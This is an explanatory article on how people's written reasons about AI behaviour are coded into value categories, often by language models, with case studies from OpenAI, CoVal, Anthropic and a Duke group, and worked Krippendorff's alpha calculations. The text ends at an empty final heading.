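# Automated coding of human value rationales: agreement with human coders, bias and circularity

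## What is a value rationale, and how is it coded?

A value rationale is a free-text explanation of what a person values or why they prefer something. In AI research, people write rationales when asked how a chatbot should behave or why they preferred one answer to another. Coding turns these texts into data. A coder assigns categories to each text by written rules, and researchers can then count how many people asked for honesty or privacy, for example. Social scientists have long done this by hand. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do much of this work, and developers use the counts when they write down how a model should behave.

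For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected rationales from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They asked each participant to imagine instructing an AI language model and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should show and the behaviour it should avoid. The median answer is 40 words long, and answers range from two to 1,655 words.

Suppose a participant wrote "Don't lecture me, just give me the facts," an invented sentence that resembles the real ones. Suppose also that there are only two categories: truthfulness, meaning that the AI should give accurate information, and autonomy, meaning that it should let users make up their own minds. One reader assigns truthfulness because the participant asks for "facts", and autonomy because she takes "don't lecture me" as a wish to judge the evidence for oneself. A second reader assigns only autonomy.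 He thinks the participant is objecting to moralizing, not to false answers, and that "the facts" means whatever is left once the moralizing is removed. The participant may also dislike lectures because they are long or condescending, and want brevity or better manners, in which case neither category applies. Careful readers can disagree here because the sentence is too short to settle what the participant meant, and they cannot ask.

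### What a written reason adds to a choice

Alignment means steering the behaviour of AI systems towards a set of preferences or values. In the dominant technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those picks, then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

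The picks come without reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of such comparisons. A user types a nonsense sentence, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both responses politely ask for clarification. The first is short and asks the user to rephrase in English. The second is longer, picks out the two unknown words and offers help once the user has explained them. The annotator, the person doing the comparing, preferred the second and wrote that the first came across as "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive. A developer who saw only the choice might well have assumed the annotator liked the extra detail and trained the model to write more, when the annotator wanted it to be less rude.

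Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a choice between two responses also doesn't show how strong the preference is. It doesn't separate personal taste from a view of the public good, and it can't record a wish that neither response raised.

Written reasons have their own limits. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate how much qualities such as safety and factuality mattered to them in general, and later how much each had mattered when they picked a model in conversation. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. People may find it hard to state their preferences in the abstract, or someone who cares about safety may have had conversations in which it never came up. These were ratings on a scale, but written answers probably show the same gap between general statements about AI and reasons for a particular choice. Bell and colleagues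 found that the reasons given for choices in HelpSteer2 focused on direct and correct answers, while the general statements in PRISM raised tone, fairness and safety much more often. Omissions are also hard to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the PRISM answers as "top of mind" responses, so a participant who never mentions privacy may take it for granted.

### Codebooks and kinds of coding

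A codebook lists the categories that coders apply, with definitions, rules and examples. In single-label coding, every text goes into exactly one category. The percentages conveniently add up to 100, but coding the first reader above would mean dropping either truthfulness or autonomy. Multi-label coding allows several categories per text, or none, and suits value rationales much better. One PRISM participant wanted the AI to be friendly and uplifting, to show nothing vile or unethical, to remember past conversations and to be always respectful. No single category would cover all of this. Even splitting the statement into separate principles is not straightforward. Bell and colleagues had a language model do this, and their printed example has three principles but omits the request for respect.

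The drawback of multi-label coding is that coders can disagree in more ways. They can differ over whether each category applies and over how many categories to assign to a text.

Deductive coding applies a fixed codebook, often based on a theory, while inductive coding builds the categories from the texts. An inductive coder writes provisional labels while reading, merges some, splits others, and then rereads the texts. A fixed codebook makes studies comparable, but it has no category for a rationale that nobody foresaw. Inductive coding can add one, though a second team might well build different categories from the same texts.

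In practice researchers mix the two. For Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, one researcher first read all 1,500 PRISM answers and labelled 400 of them freely. The pair then tried to have a language model build a codebook by itself, giving it the answers in sequence. Its categories were useful and coherent at first but became too broad or redundant as it read more answers, and the model rarely corrected them. So the researchers instead used ValueCompass, an existing codebook with roots in psychology. They added two categories they had found in their reading, for AI that imitates a human and AI that seeks a relationship with the user, and rewrote three others.

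### How a language model applies a codebook

A model coder is a language model that receives the codebook as part of its prompt, the written instructions it works from. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's prompt starts with instructions to apply only the listed categories and to code only what is clearly in the text. It then lists 51 categories, most with a definition of a line or less. For each category, the model has to cite its evidence and reasoning before it assigns a mark. The mark is 1 if the writer wants the thing, −1 if the writer wants its opposite, 0 if the statement is mixed or unclear, and "N/A" if there is no evidence either way. The prompt ends with a worked example and the answers to be coded. The model returns its marks in a fixed format that a program can tally.

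Under these rules, "just give me the facts" would probably get a 1 for "truthful", the category for reliance on accurate, verifiable facts. "Don't lecture me" is still hard to code. It could get a −1 for "influential", the category for AI that takes positions and tries to sway users. But the researchers placed objections to condescension under politeness, and objections to guardrails and political correctness under "social order", and an objection to being lectured could fit any of the three. The instruction to code only explicit statements does not help much here, because the statement is explicit but its meaning is ambiguous.

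Small features of a prompt may also matter. This prompt has a category "truthful" and a separate category "honest", for being truthful in words and actions. In the worked example, a writer wants AI "to tell the truth", and the sample output marks "truthful" and omits "honest" without explaining the difference. The sample output also includes a −1, presumably to illustrate that mark, but the evidence given for it, a remark that AI should not be too smart, does not appear in the sample answer. A human coder would ignore this slip, but it is hard to know whether a model does.

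Models given the same prompt can still differ in how much evidence they require to code a value as present. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals that people and models draw from stories, had two language models answer yes or no for each of ten values on the same 588 human-written morals. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8%. The study coded morals rather than value rationales, but the task is the same kind of multi-label coding, and one model's output alone would not reveal this difference.

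### What counts as a value

Every codebook of values assumes some account of what a value is, but alignment research often does not provide one. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values.

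How a codebook defines a value affects what coders count, as when a participant asks for short answers. A coder should count this request if a value is whatever a person prefers, but not if a value has to be a broader goal that holds across situations. The choice of definition therefore affects how many people "express a value" and how the categories rank. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that their codebook does not address specific requests for brevity, yet they also describe the category "interpretability" as including requests for concise output. Two coders could each cite the paper and code the same sentence differently.

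The 79% needs some caution because the review is itself a coding exercise. Its coders agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was only 0.247. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rates in their table average about 70%. The sample also leans toward preference learning, because they found papers by following citations to four well-known works that are all about learning from human preferences or closely tied to it. A high share of papers that equate values with preferences is therefore not surprising. Still, the 79% would have to be badly wrong for most of these papers to define value.

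Researchers who define values usually take their definition from psychology. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, found that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory is the most widely used in studies of the values that language models express. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He identifies ten values and arranges them in a circle so that those with similar motivations are adjacent and those that conflict are opposite.

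| Value | Goal | Place on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
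| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

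Schwartz (2022) holds that any attitude typically has implications for more than one value, which is a good argument for multi-label coding. The circle of values also implies that some disagreements between coders are worse than others. Two coders who split between tradition and conformity have nearly agreed, while a split between power and universalism means that one of them has misread the text. A simple count of matches treats both cases alike. Since people differ mainly in how they rank the values, a tally of mentions also misses much of what the theory describes.

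Schwartz's ten values may not cover everything people want from AI. Schwartz reports that researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought might be missing, and that the analysis found no further basic value. But those items concerned goals in people's own lives, and a request for accurate output is not such a goal. ValueCompass addresses this by adding groups of categories for usability and human-likeness. The usability group includes "truthful", the most frequent request in PRISM by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's count.

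Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, is the other common source of categories. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) notes that computational work on moral language often draws on it. The theory traces moral judgement to a few intuitive concerns, each with a positive and a negative pole. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) lists care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation, and adds that many versions include liberty/oppression. A newer questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality, so two studies that follow the theory can still use different categories. The foundations fit objections to hate speech or censorship reasonably well, but they have no obvious place for a participant's wish that the AI admit when it is unsure.

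### Consistent and wrong

Coding is reliable if repeated or independent coding gives the same result, and valid if the categories capture what the writer meant or the concept the researchers set out to measure. Coding can be reliable without being valid.

Two coders can agree perfectly and still misapply a category, as "autonomy" in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's codebook shows. A 1 in this category means that the writer wants the AI to operate without human control. Suppose two coders skip the definition and use the everyday sense of the word, as the two readers did at the start. Some PRISM participants want the AI to "leave the decision to the human", and both coders mark every such answer 1. They agree perfectly, but their table would show a sizeable group of people who want AI free of human control, when those people asked for nearly the opposite. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded such wishes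 as −1 under "influential", a mark they gave to 265 answers for reasons of user agency or bias. They found only one participant who wanted autonomy in their sense.

A model coder that misread the label in this way could repeat the mistake across all 1,500 answers, and again on a second run. Agreement between the two runs would then be high despite the error. To find it, someone would have to compare the coded answers with the definition or ask the people who wrote the answers.

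## Where does alignment research already rely on model-coded rationales?

OpenAI, Anthropic and a group at Duke University have each used language models to turn people's words about AI into categories, criteria or principles. When the researchers tested the results, they mostly checked whether people liked the end product or whether it predicted people's choices. They reported much less on whether a careful human reader would have sorted the texts the same way.

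### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants saw between five and twenty prompts on contested subjects, each with four possible responses. They ranked the responses and explained their rankings, but did not comment on the Spec itself. They had to be able to read English, though they could write the explanations in their native language.

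To find where the participants and the Spec diverged, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement between rankings, not coding accuracy, because the written explanations were not used to calculate it.

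OpenAI used the participants' explanations to look for changes that would bring the Spec closer to their views. In the automated version, a reasoning model examined the rankings and explanations where people and the Spec disagreed and proposed changes. OpenAI tested each proposal with the model ranker and kept those that raised the ranker's agreement with the participants, a process that could be criticized as circular. In the other version, a researcher read the material and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' explanations supported, refuted or did not comment on the intent behind each change, which is deductive coding with a codebook of three categories.

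It is hard to judge whether a participant's explanation of one choice supports a general rule. Suppose a participant prefers a response about immigration that gives both sides, and writes "it lets me decide" (an invented example). The explanation supports balance in that conversation, but a coder has to guess whether it supports a rule for all political questions. OpenAI concedes that the step from one conversation to a general rule is "not an exact science" and that only asking people about the proposed change would settle the matter. It did not ask the participants about the final proposals, and it does not report how often a human reader agreed with the model's judgements of support.

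It does describe one case where the researcher inferred from a conversation that participants would want a model to attend to indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated version missed this. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but nobody would have known about the omission if a person had not also read the material.

A coding error in this study would not have gone straight into the Spec, because staff revised the proposals by hand and reviewed them internally. In that review, they weighed risks that participants had little reason to consider, such as mass political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed others and set the rest aside. This kind of review can stop a bad proposal, but it is much less likely to catch something participants wanted that the model overlooked, because the reviewers start from the proposals.

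### How the criteria became CoVal

The participants had also rated criteria for each prompt from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (the response should do this). They saw six ready-made criteria and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned this material into a public dataset of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response.

Language-model classifiers first removed criteria that ignored the instructions ("+1"), were unclear, had little to do with the prompt, or were too subjective or contradictory to apply. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Hitzig and colleagues do not report how many criteria the classifiers removed or how often a person would have made the same decisions.

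Removing "+1" loses nothing, but the example given of a contradictory criterion, "be neutral and take a position on one side", could well be read as a request to present both sides fairly and then say which is stronger. The published rubric for a question about universal basic income includes a similar criterion, which asks for thorough information on the positives and negatives so that the response can reach a conclusion. On that reading, the classifiers kept one participant's request and removed another's because of how they were phrased. If the classifiers removed more criteria from people who write tersely or in a second language, those people would have less influence on the rubrics.

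CoVal-full, one of CoVal's two versions, keeps every criterion that passed the filter, including ones that contradict each other, for an average of 15.4 per prompt. To score a response, the researchers multiply the average rating of each criterion it satisfies by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. They add up the results and divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion with sixteen raters therefore counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average rating. A written-in criterion was rated only by its author, so if the author gave it a 10, it counts as much as a ready-made criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average.

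CoVal-core is a shorter version with at most four criteria per prompt. A language model helped rewrite all criteria as positive requests, merge those with the same meaning, and select the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other. People reviewed the results, though Hitzig and colleagues do not report how much the reviewers changed.

Merging criteria can change their meaning. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. A criterion in CoVal-full is to avoid "endorsing or repeating" such stereotypes, while the corresponding criterion in CoVal-core is to "challenge" them. A response that explained the law without addressing the stereotype would meet the first criterion but not the second. The merged criterion may have also absorbed another participant's suggestion to give examples of successful women, which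 would explain the stronger verb, but it misrepresents the participant who only wanted the model not to endorse or repeat the stereotype.

The reverse happened with a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. CoVal-full has one criterion that the response should point out patriarchal power dynamics and drawbacks for women, and another that it should stick to economics and leave out moral commentary. CoVal-core has the instruction to "mention how polygyny affects gender equality." The participant who wanted only economics was outvoted, which is unavoidable for some participants when the list is short. But the milder wording of the other request was a coding decision, and a different coder could have kept the reference to power dynamics.

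Anyone can find such cases by comparing the two versions, but not mistakes in the filtering, because CoVal-full contains only criteria that passed the classifiers. OpenAI released a dataset from the original study in August 2025. If it includes the unfiltered criteria, outsiders could code the removed ones themselves.

### What the CoVal follow-up tested

Hitzig and colleagues tested in a follow-up study whether the rubrics predict what people prefer. They recruited 982 raters, 685 from the original study and 297 new, and used 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, they took the response that the original participants had ranked highest. A language model rewrote it in up to three steps, adding one criterion from CoVal-full at each step. For comparison, the model also rewrote the original response the same number of times without the criteria, only to improve clarity and general helpfulness.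 Raters then ranked the original and the two rewrites.

The rewrite without criteria is a sensible control. If people simply like a response better after a model has polished it, they should like both rewrites.

Raters preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in slightly over 60% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. This held for both versions of the rubrics, CoVal-full and CoVal-core, and for old and new raters. The researchers also averaged the raters' rankings for each prompt and measured how often the CoVal score put pairs of responses in the same order. This concordance was .75 for CoVal-full and .76 for CoVal-core, or about 2.3 of the three possible pairs.

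The two results are compatible because individual raters disagree. If 65 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, a score that favours A matches the majority preference but agrees with only 65% of the raters, which is the most any score could achieve on that pair.

The rubrics therefore contain information about people's preferences, including those of people who did not help write them, but how much is less clear. On the original four responses, concordance with the crowd was only .61 for CoVal-full and .58 for CoVal-core, even though the same participants had supplied both the rankings and the ratings. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the follow-up results because the sets of responses differed. That difference may explain the gap. The original responses represented different viewpoints, so ranking them often meant choosing between values.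 The follow-up responses were three versions of one popular answer, and raters may have been judging mostly how complete each version was.

The follow-up also does not test the filtering. A criterion that the classifiers wrongly removed had no effect on the scores, and the researchers did not build unfiltered rubrics for comparison. Small errors might not have shown up anyway. CoVal-full and CoVal-core put the responses in the same order about 90% of the time, although CoVal-full has around fifteen criteria per prompt and CoVal-core has at most four. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that CoVal-core preserves most of the signal. But if dropping or rewording most of a rubric changes the result so little, a good result is weak evidence that the model filtered and merged correctly.

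Scoring also requires judging whether a response meets a criterion. Hitzig and colleagues do not say who or what made this judgement, and one of their examples looks wrong. In it, a parent asks for help in talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat, one of the models they scored, gets the point for this, although its response never affirms it. The response leaves a blank for the family's belief and advises the parent to stress kindness and respect. The criteria in CoVal-core are meant to be compatible, but the same rubric also requires a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, which is hard to reconcile with the affirmation.

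### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

Anthropic gave its language model, Claude, a larger role in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week, asking a fixed list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. It then sorted the interviews into categories, rated each person's attitude to AI from 1 to 7 and picked out representative quotes. A small team of researchers analysed the results and checked the quotes for identifying details. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude and guide further research, which is a looser link to model behaviour than at OpenAI.

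Claude assigned each person one primary category for what they most wanted from AI. The most common was "professional excellence" (18.8% of people), followed by "personal transformation" (13.7%), "life management" (13.5%) and "time freedom" (11.1%). These shares depend heavily on how the interview went, because many people began with productivity and mentioned something else only after Claude asked what they hoped to gain from it. Someone who wanted to automate emails, for example, turned out to want more time with family. Claude might have counted that person under professional excellence if the interview had stopped one question earlier.

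Forcing a choice also makes some cases arbitrary. Anthropic defines "societal transformation" as using AI for broad human flourishing "rather than personal gain". Under this category, it quotes a software engineer in Poland who hopes AI will help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder and says this matters most. The category is defensible because a cure would help many families, but a coder could also reasonably treat the hope as mainly about the daughter.

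Claude could assign each respondent several categories of concern, and the average was 2.3. Unreliability was the most common, at 26.7%, but the same study elsewhere puts it at 37%. The lower figure comes from answers to a question about ways AI could develop that would go against the person's values, while for the higher one Claude looked for the problem anywhere in the interview. Both may be accurate, but anyone who quotes "the share of users who worry about unreliability" has to choose between them.

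Some of the published quotes raise doubts about the boundaries between categories. The misinformation category covers deepfakes, propaganda and the erosion of shared reality, but one of its quotes is about an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong, and so imposes a permanent "fact-check tax". This closely matches the definition of unreliability, which mentions inaccuracy and the burden of verification. The person may have received both labels, or may have talked about deepfakes elsewhere, but the quote is still an odd illustration of misinformation.

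Anthropic also reports that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times more likely to fear becoming dependent on it. It argues that if the order of the questions had produced such links, the effect would have been roughly equal across topics, which it was not. That is a fair argument about the interview, but it does not rule out an effect of the coding. A model coder could mark a remark about confiding in Claude at night as both support and dependence, and this would happen more often with emotional topics than with topics such as jobs.

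Anthropic's main report contains no comparison with human labels and no agreement coefficient for any of these classifiers, though a separate appendix describes the methods in more detail. Checking the classifiers against human coders would be laborious because the coders would need to read many of the 70 languages, but it would be worthwhile, particularly for the regional comparisons. By Claude's ratings, 35.6% of respondents in Western Europe and 24.2% in sub-Saharan Africa viewed AI negatively. Part of that gap could come from Claude's coding if it interprets politeness or complaint differently across languages.

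Anthropic has published checks of this kind before. Its June 2025 study of conversations with Claude reported that human raters agreed with the model 84.3% of the time on the type of emotional conversation, 89.8% on pushback and 93.9% on a screener for content creation. Anthropic also tested a sentiment classifier on film reviews, and 92.4% of its labels were correct. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, and they are weak evidence about the 2026 classifiers, which applied different categories to different texts. Outsiders have some material to work with, because Anthropic released the interviews from an earlier test of the interviewer on 1,250 professionals.

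Anthropic's follow-up, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (April 2026), relied even more on Claude's interpretation. Claude inferred people's occupations, their career stages, whether they felt their jobs were at risk, and how much more productive AI had made them from what they happened to mention. The interviewer had not asked directly about many of these things, and Anthropic warns that the inferences could be wrong. Career stage was available for only about half of the respondents, and 42% gave no clear indication of their productivity.

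The average productivity rating was 5.1 on a 7-point scale where 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and 3 to 7 are increasingly large gains. A coder who is unsure and picks the middle of this scale therefore records a gain, whereas the middle of an ordinary scale would be neutral. Claude gave a 5 to a person who had finished a four-hour job in half the time, which seems reasonable, but the few published examples aren't enough to tell how it handled vaguer answers.

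### Grounded constitutional AI

In this field, a constitution is a list of principles that developers use to train a model. In January 2026, Bell and colleagues (the Duke group behind the "flurk" example) presented grounded constitutional AI, a method for deriving a constitution from people's written reasons. It combines the reasons that annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer2 with the general statements about AI in PRISM.

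A language model first rewrites each text as one or more general principles. For HelpSteer2, the researchers tell the model to leave out specifics and to write a single principle unless the annotator clearly described several. They then convert each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and group neighbouring principles into clusters. For PRISM, they chose a clustering method meant to keep less common views, assuming that a cluster should represent at least three principles. A language model then summarizes the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster.

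Selection works differently for the two sources. For each principle from HelpSteer2, a language model labels which response in a pair fits the principle better, or labels the principle irrelevant to that pair. The principle's score is the number of relevant pairs where the model's pick matches the annotator's, divided by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. A principle that is relevant to ten pairs and matches on all of them scores 10/19, or .53. One that is relevant to 1,000 pairs and matches on 600 scores 600/1,009, or .59. Adding nine keeps a principle from scoring high by chance on a few pairs, but it also means a vague principle about clarity can outscore a precise one about a rare danger. The PRISM statements are included partly to make up for this.

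PRISM has no pairs of responses to predict, so the researchers rank its clusters by how tightly the principles in each one are grouped. They treat tightness as a rough sign of consensus, but it measures how similar the wording is, not how many people agree. Thirty people who ask for honesty in different ways could rank below five who ask for friendliness in nearly the same way. Some of the similarity comes from the language model, which had already rewritten everyone's statements in its own style.

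The finished constitution has ten principles, five from each source. They include accuracy, respect, impartiality and clear instructions. None mentions privacy, although Bell and colleagues quote a PRISM participant who ranked user privacy among the most important principles. The omission may not mean much, because the researchers kept the list to ten to make it easier to evaluate and suggest a much longer one for actual use.

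The evaluation compared the method with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a model infers principles from the choices alone. Of 51 people who saw a constitution from each method, 41 personally preferred the grounded one and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 favored it, 2 favored the other, and 6 rated them equally. The margins were smaller for coherence (25 to 9) and for whether a diverse community could accept it (25 to 10).

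When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the advantage disappeared. The two methods' principles did not differ significantly in how much people agreed with them, how suitable people thought they were for governing AI, or six of seven other qualities. On the seventh, fairness, the older method's principles scored higher, at 4.33 against 4.08 out of 5. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. That seems right, since the older method's ten principles were individually unobjectionable but were all variations on giving clear, detailed and helpful answers, which made the set rather narrow.

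The comparison can't show how much the written reasons contributed, because the older method used only the choices in HelpSteer2, while the grounded method added both the annotators' reasons and all the PRISM material. All 70 survey answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution, and these are mainly PRISM's themes, so PRISM may account for most of the result. A version built from HelpSteer2 with reasons but without PRISM would have helped to separate the effect of the reasons from that of PRISM.

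A constitution can also be popular without being faithful to the views it was meant to reflect. A model that wrote ten sensible principles without reading any PRISM answers might have done just as well in the survey. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their selection scores are far removed from human input, that the people who supplied the views never saw the principles, and that the constitution is only a candidate for those people to discuss and ratify.

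They also trained two copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, one on each constitution, and gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the responses from the copy trained on the grounded constitution and 37% of those from the other. The two copies scored nearly the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. The choice of principles can evidently change how a model behaves, so a mistake in deriving them could affect its behavior in practice.

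In this part of the project, human researchers coded both the survey answers and the models' responses. They coded a sample of each twice, settled their disagreements in discussion and then coded the rest individually. They do not report how often they had disagreed, which would have been a useful baseline for how closely human coders agree with one another on the same texts.

The projects divided the work between models and people as follows.

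| Project | What models did | What people did | Reported validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | Ranked responses by the Spec, proposed changes, judged whether explanations supported changes | Ranked responses and explained why; researchers drafted, revised and reviewed changes | About 80% agreement between participants' and model's rankings; no figure for the coding of explanations |
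| CoVal (Hitzig and colleagues) | Filtered criteria, helped to rewrite and merge them | Rated and wrote criteria; researchers reviewed the core set | Higher-scored response won just over 60% of comparisons; concordance of .75 to .76 with the crowd; no figure for the filtering |
| 81,000 interviews (Anthropic) | Interviewed, classified, rated attitudes, picked quotes | Analysed results, checked quotes for identifying details | No agreement coefficient in the main report; methods in a separate appendix |
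| Grounded constitutional AI (Bell and colleagues) | Rewrote texts as principles, summarized clusters, judged which responses fit a principle | Wrote the original reasons and statements; researchers set the selection rules and coded the evaluation data | 41 of 51 people preferred the constitution to one from an older method; no figure for fidelity to the original texts |

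## How does Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement, and what score is enough?

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts on which two coders give the same answer. But coders also match by chance, and far more often for some categories than for others. If only a few people mention privacy, two coders who answered "no" almost every time without reading the texts would agree on almost all of them.

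Many coefficients correct for luck. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), two of them dominate: Krippendorff's alpha in communication research and Cohen's kappa in other fields. Alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed, compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

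Observed disagreement is the share of paired marks on the same text that differ. Expected disagreement is the chance that two marks drawn at random from all the coders' marks, whatever the text, differ. Alpha is negative if observed disagreement is higher than expected disagreement.

### Two categories with 90% agreement

Suppose two coders read 100 rationales and decide whether each one asks for privacy and whether it asks for truthfulness. For privacy, both say yes to 5 and no to 85, and they disagree on the other 10, with each coder saying yes to 5 of those. For truthfulness, both say yes to 45 and no to 45, and they disagree on the other 10, again with each coder saying yes to 5. Raw agreement is 90% for both categories.

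Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates alpha from a coincidence matrix, which counts pairs of marks. Each text's pair is counted twice, once in each order, so it doesn't matter which coder gave which mark. For the privacy code, the 85 texts with two "no" marks become 170 no–no pairs, the 5 with two "yes" marks become 10 yes–yes pairs, and each text on which the coders disagreed adds one no–yes and one yes–no pair.

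| Privacy | No | Yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Of the 200 pairs, 20 do not match, so observed disagreement is .10. There are 180 "no" marks and 20 "yes" marks, and the chance that two marks drawn at random differ is (2 × 180 × 20) / (200 × 199), or .181. Alpha is 1 − .10/.181, or .45.

For truthfulness, the matrix has 90 pairs in each matching cell and 10 in each of the others, so observed disagreement is 20/200, or .10. The bag now holds 100 marks of each kind, so expected disagreement is (2 × 100 × 100) / (200 × 199), or .503. Alpha is therefore 1 − .10/.503, or .80.

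Most of the privacy marks are "no", so two random marks seldom differ, and the coders' 10% disagreement rate is more than half of what chance would produce. For truthfulness, it is only a fifth. At least one coder saw privacy in 15 texts, but they agreed on just 5 of these, compared with 45 of 55 for truthfulness. A researcher looking for every text about privacy would therefore get a rather different set from each coder.

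Very rare categories can produce strange results. If two coders both said no to privacy in 90 of 100 texts and disagreed on the other 10, they would agree 90% of the time, but alpha would be −.05. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one PRISM participant in 1,500 who wanted AI to operate without human control. If a second coder picked out only that answer, alpha for the category would be 1. If the second coder picked out none, alpha would be 0, although the two would have agreed on 1,499 answers. If neither coder ever uses a category, expected disagreement is zero and alpha can't be calculated.

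The same arithmetic explains why alpha was low in Smart and colleagues' review when coders marked whether a paper defines value. If about 79% of the marks were for "no definition", two random marks would differ about 33% of the time. The coders differed 25% of the time, which is not much less than chance.

### More coders, missing codes and ordered scales

With more than two coders, every pair of marks on a text goes into the matrix, weighted so that each mark counts once. If three of four coders choose one category and the fourth chooses another, the text yields twelve ordered pairs, six of which match. Krippendorff divides the counts by three, so the text adds two matching and two mismatching pairs, which total four, the number of marks.

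Alpha needs no special treatment for missing marks, which is convenient for studies in which each person reads only some of the texts. In Krippendorff's example, four coders and twelve texts should give 48 marks, but seven are missing. Another mark is excluded because it is the only one for its text and can't be paired. The remaining 40 marks give an alpha of .743.

A mark should count as missing only if the coder did not judge the text, but in multi-label coding a blank usually means "no". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's model coder, for example, writes "N/A" where it finds no evidence about a value. If an analyst entered those marks as missing, alpha would compare only texts in which both coders saw the value. It would measure whether they agreed that the writer wanted the value or its opposite, and leave out every disagreement about whether the value was present.

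A model's failures can disappear in the same way. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) compared 46 model configurations with human coding of 150 synthetic interviews about needs in a refugee camp. They chose alpha partly because models sometimes returned unusable codes and alpha tolerates missing data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini both had an alpha of .899, but GPT-5.4 matched the human standard in 90.7% of its runs and o4-mini in 87.5%. Unusable output may explain part of the gap, since it occurred in 2.1% of o4-mini's runs and none of GPT-5.4's. The researchers also calculated alpha from only each model's most frequent answer over seven runs, which conceals some inconsistency. Studies that treat failed output as missing should at least report how much there was.

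So far every disagreement has counted the same, but on a rating scale, such as Anthropic's 1-to-7 ratings of attitudes to AI, a 5 against a 6 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. Alpha can weight each mismatch by its size, in both observed and expected disagreement. The interval version uses the squared difference, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The ordinal version assumes only that the points are in order and measures the gap between two points by how many ratings fall in that range.

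Alpha can differ greatly depending on whether researchers treat ratings as ordered or as unrelated categories. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people rate 40 newspaper articles on how they presented a political challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Alpha was .48 with the four ratings as unrelated categories and .76 with them as ordered, because most disagreements were only one step apart. A published alpha for a rating scale is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

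Krippendorff also gives a version of alpha for categories arranged in a circle, which suits Schwartz's ten values rather well. If the values are equally spaced around the circle, a disagreement between neighbouring values would count about a tenth as much as one between opposite values. However, the values may not be equally spaced, and this version works only if each coder picks a single value per text.

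### When a text has several codes

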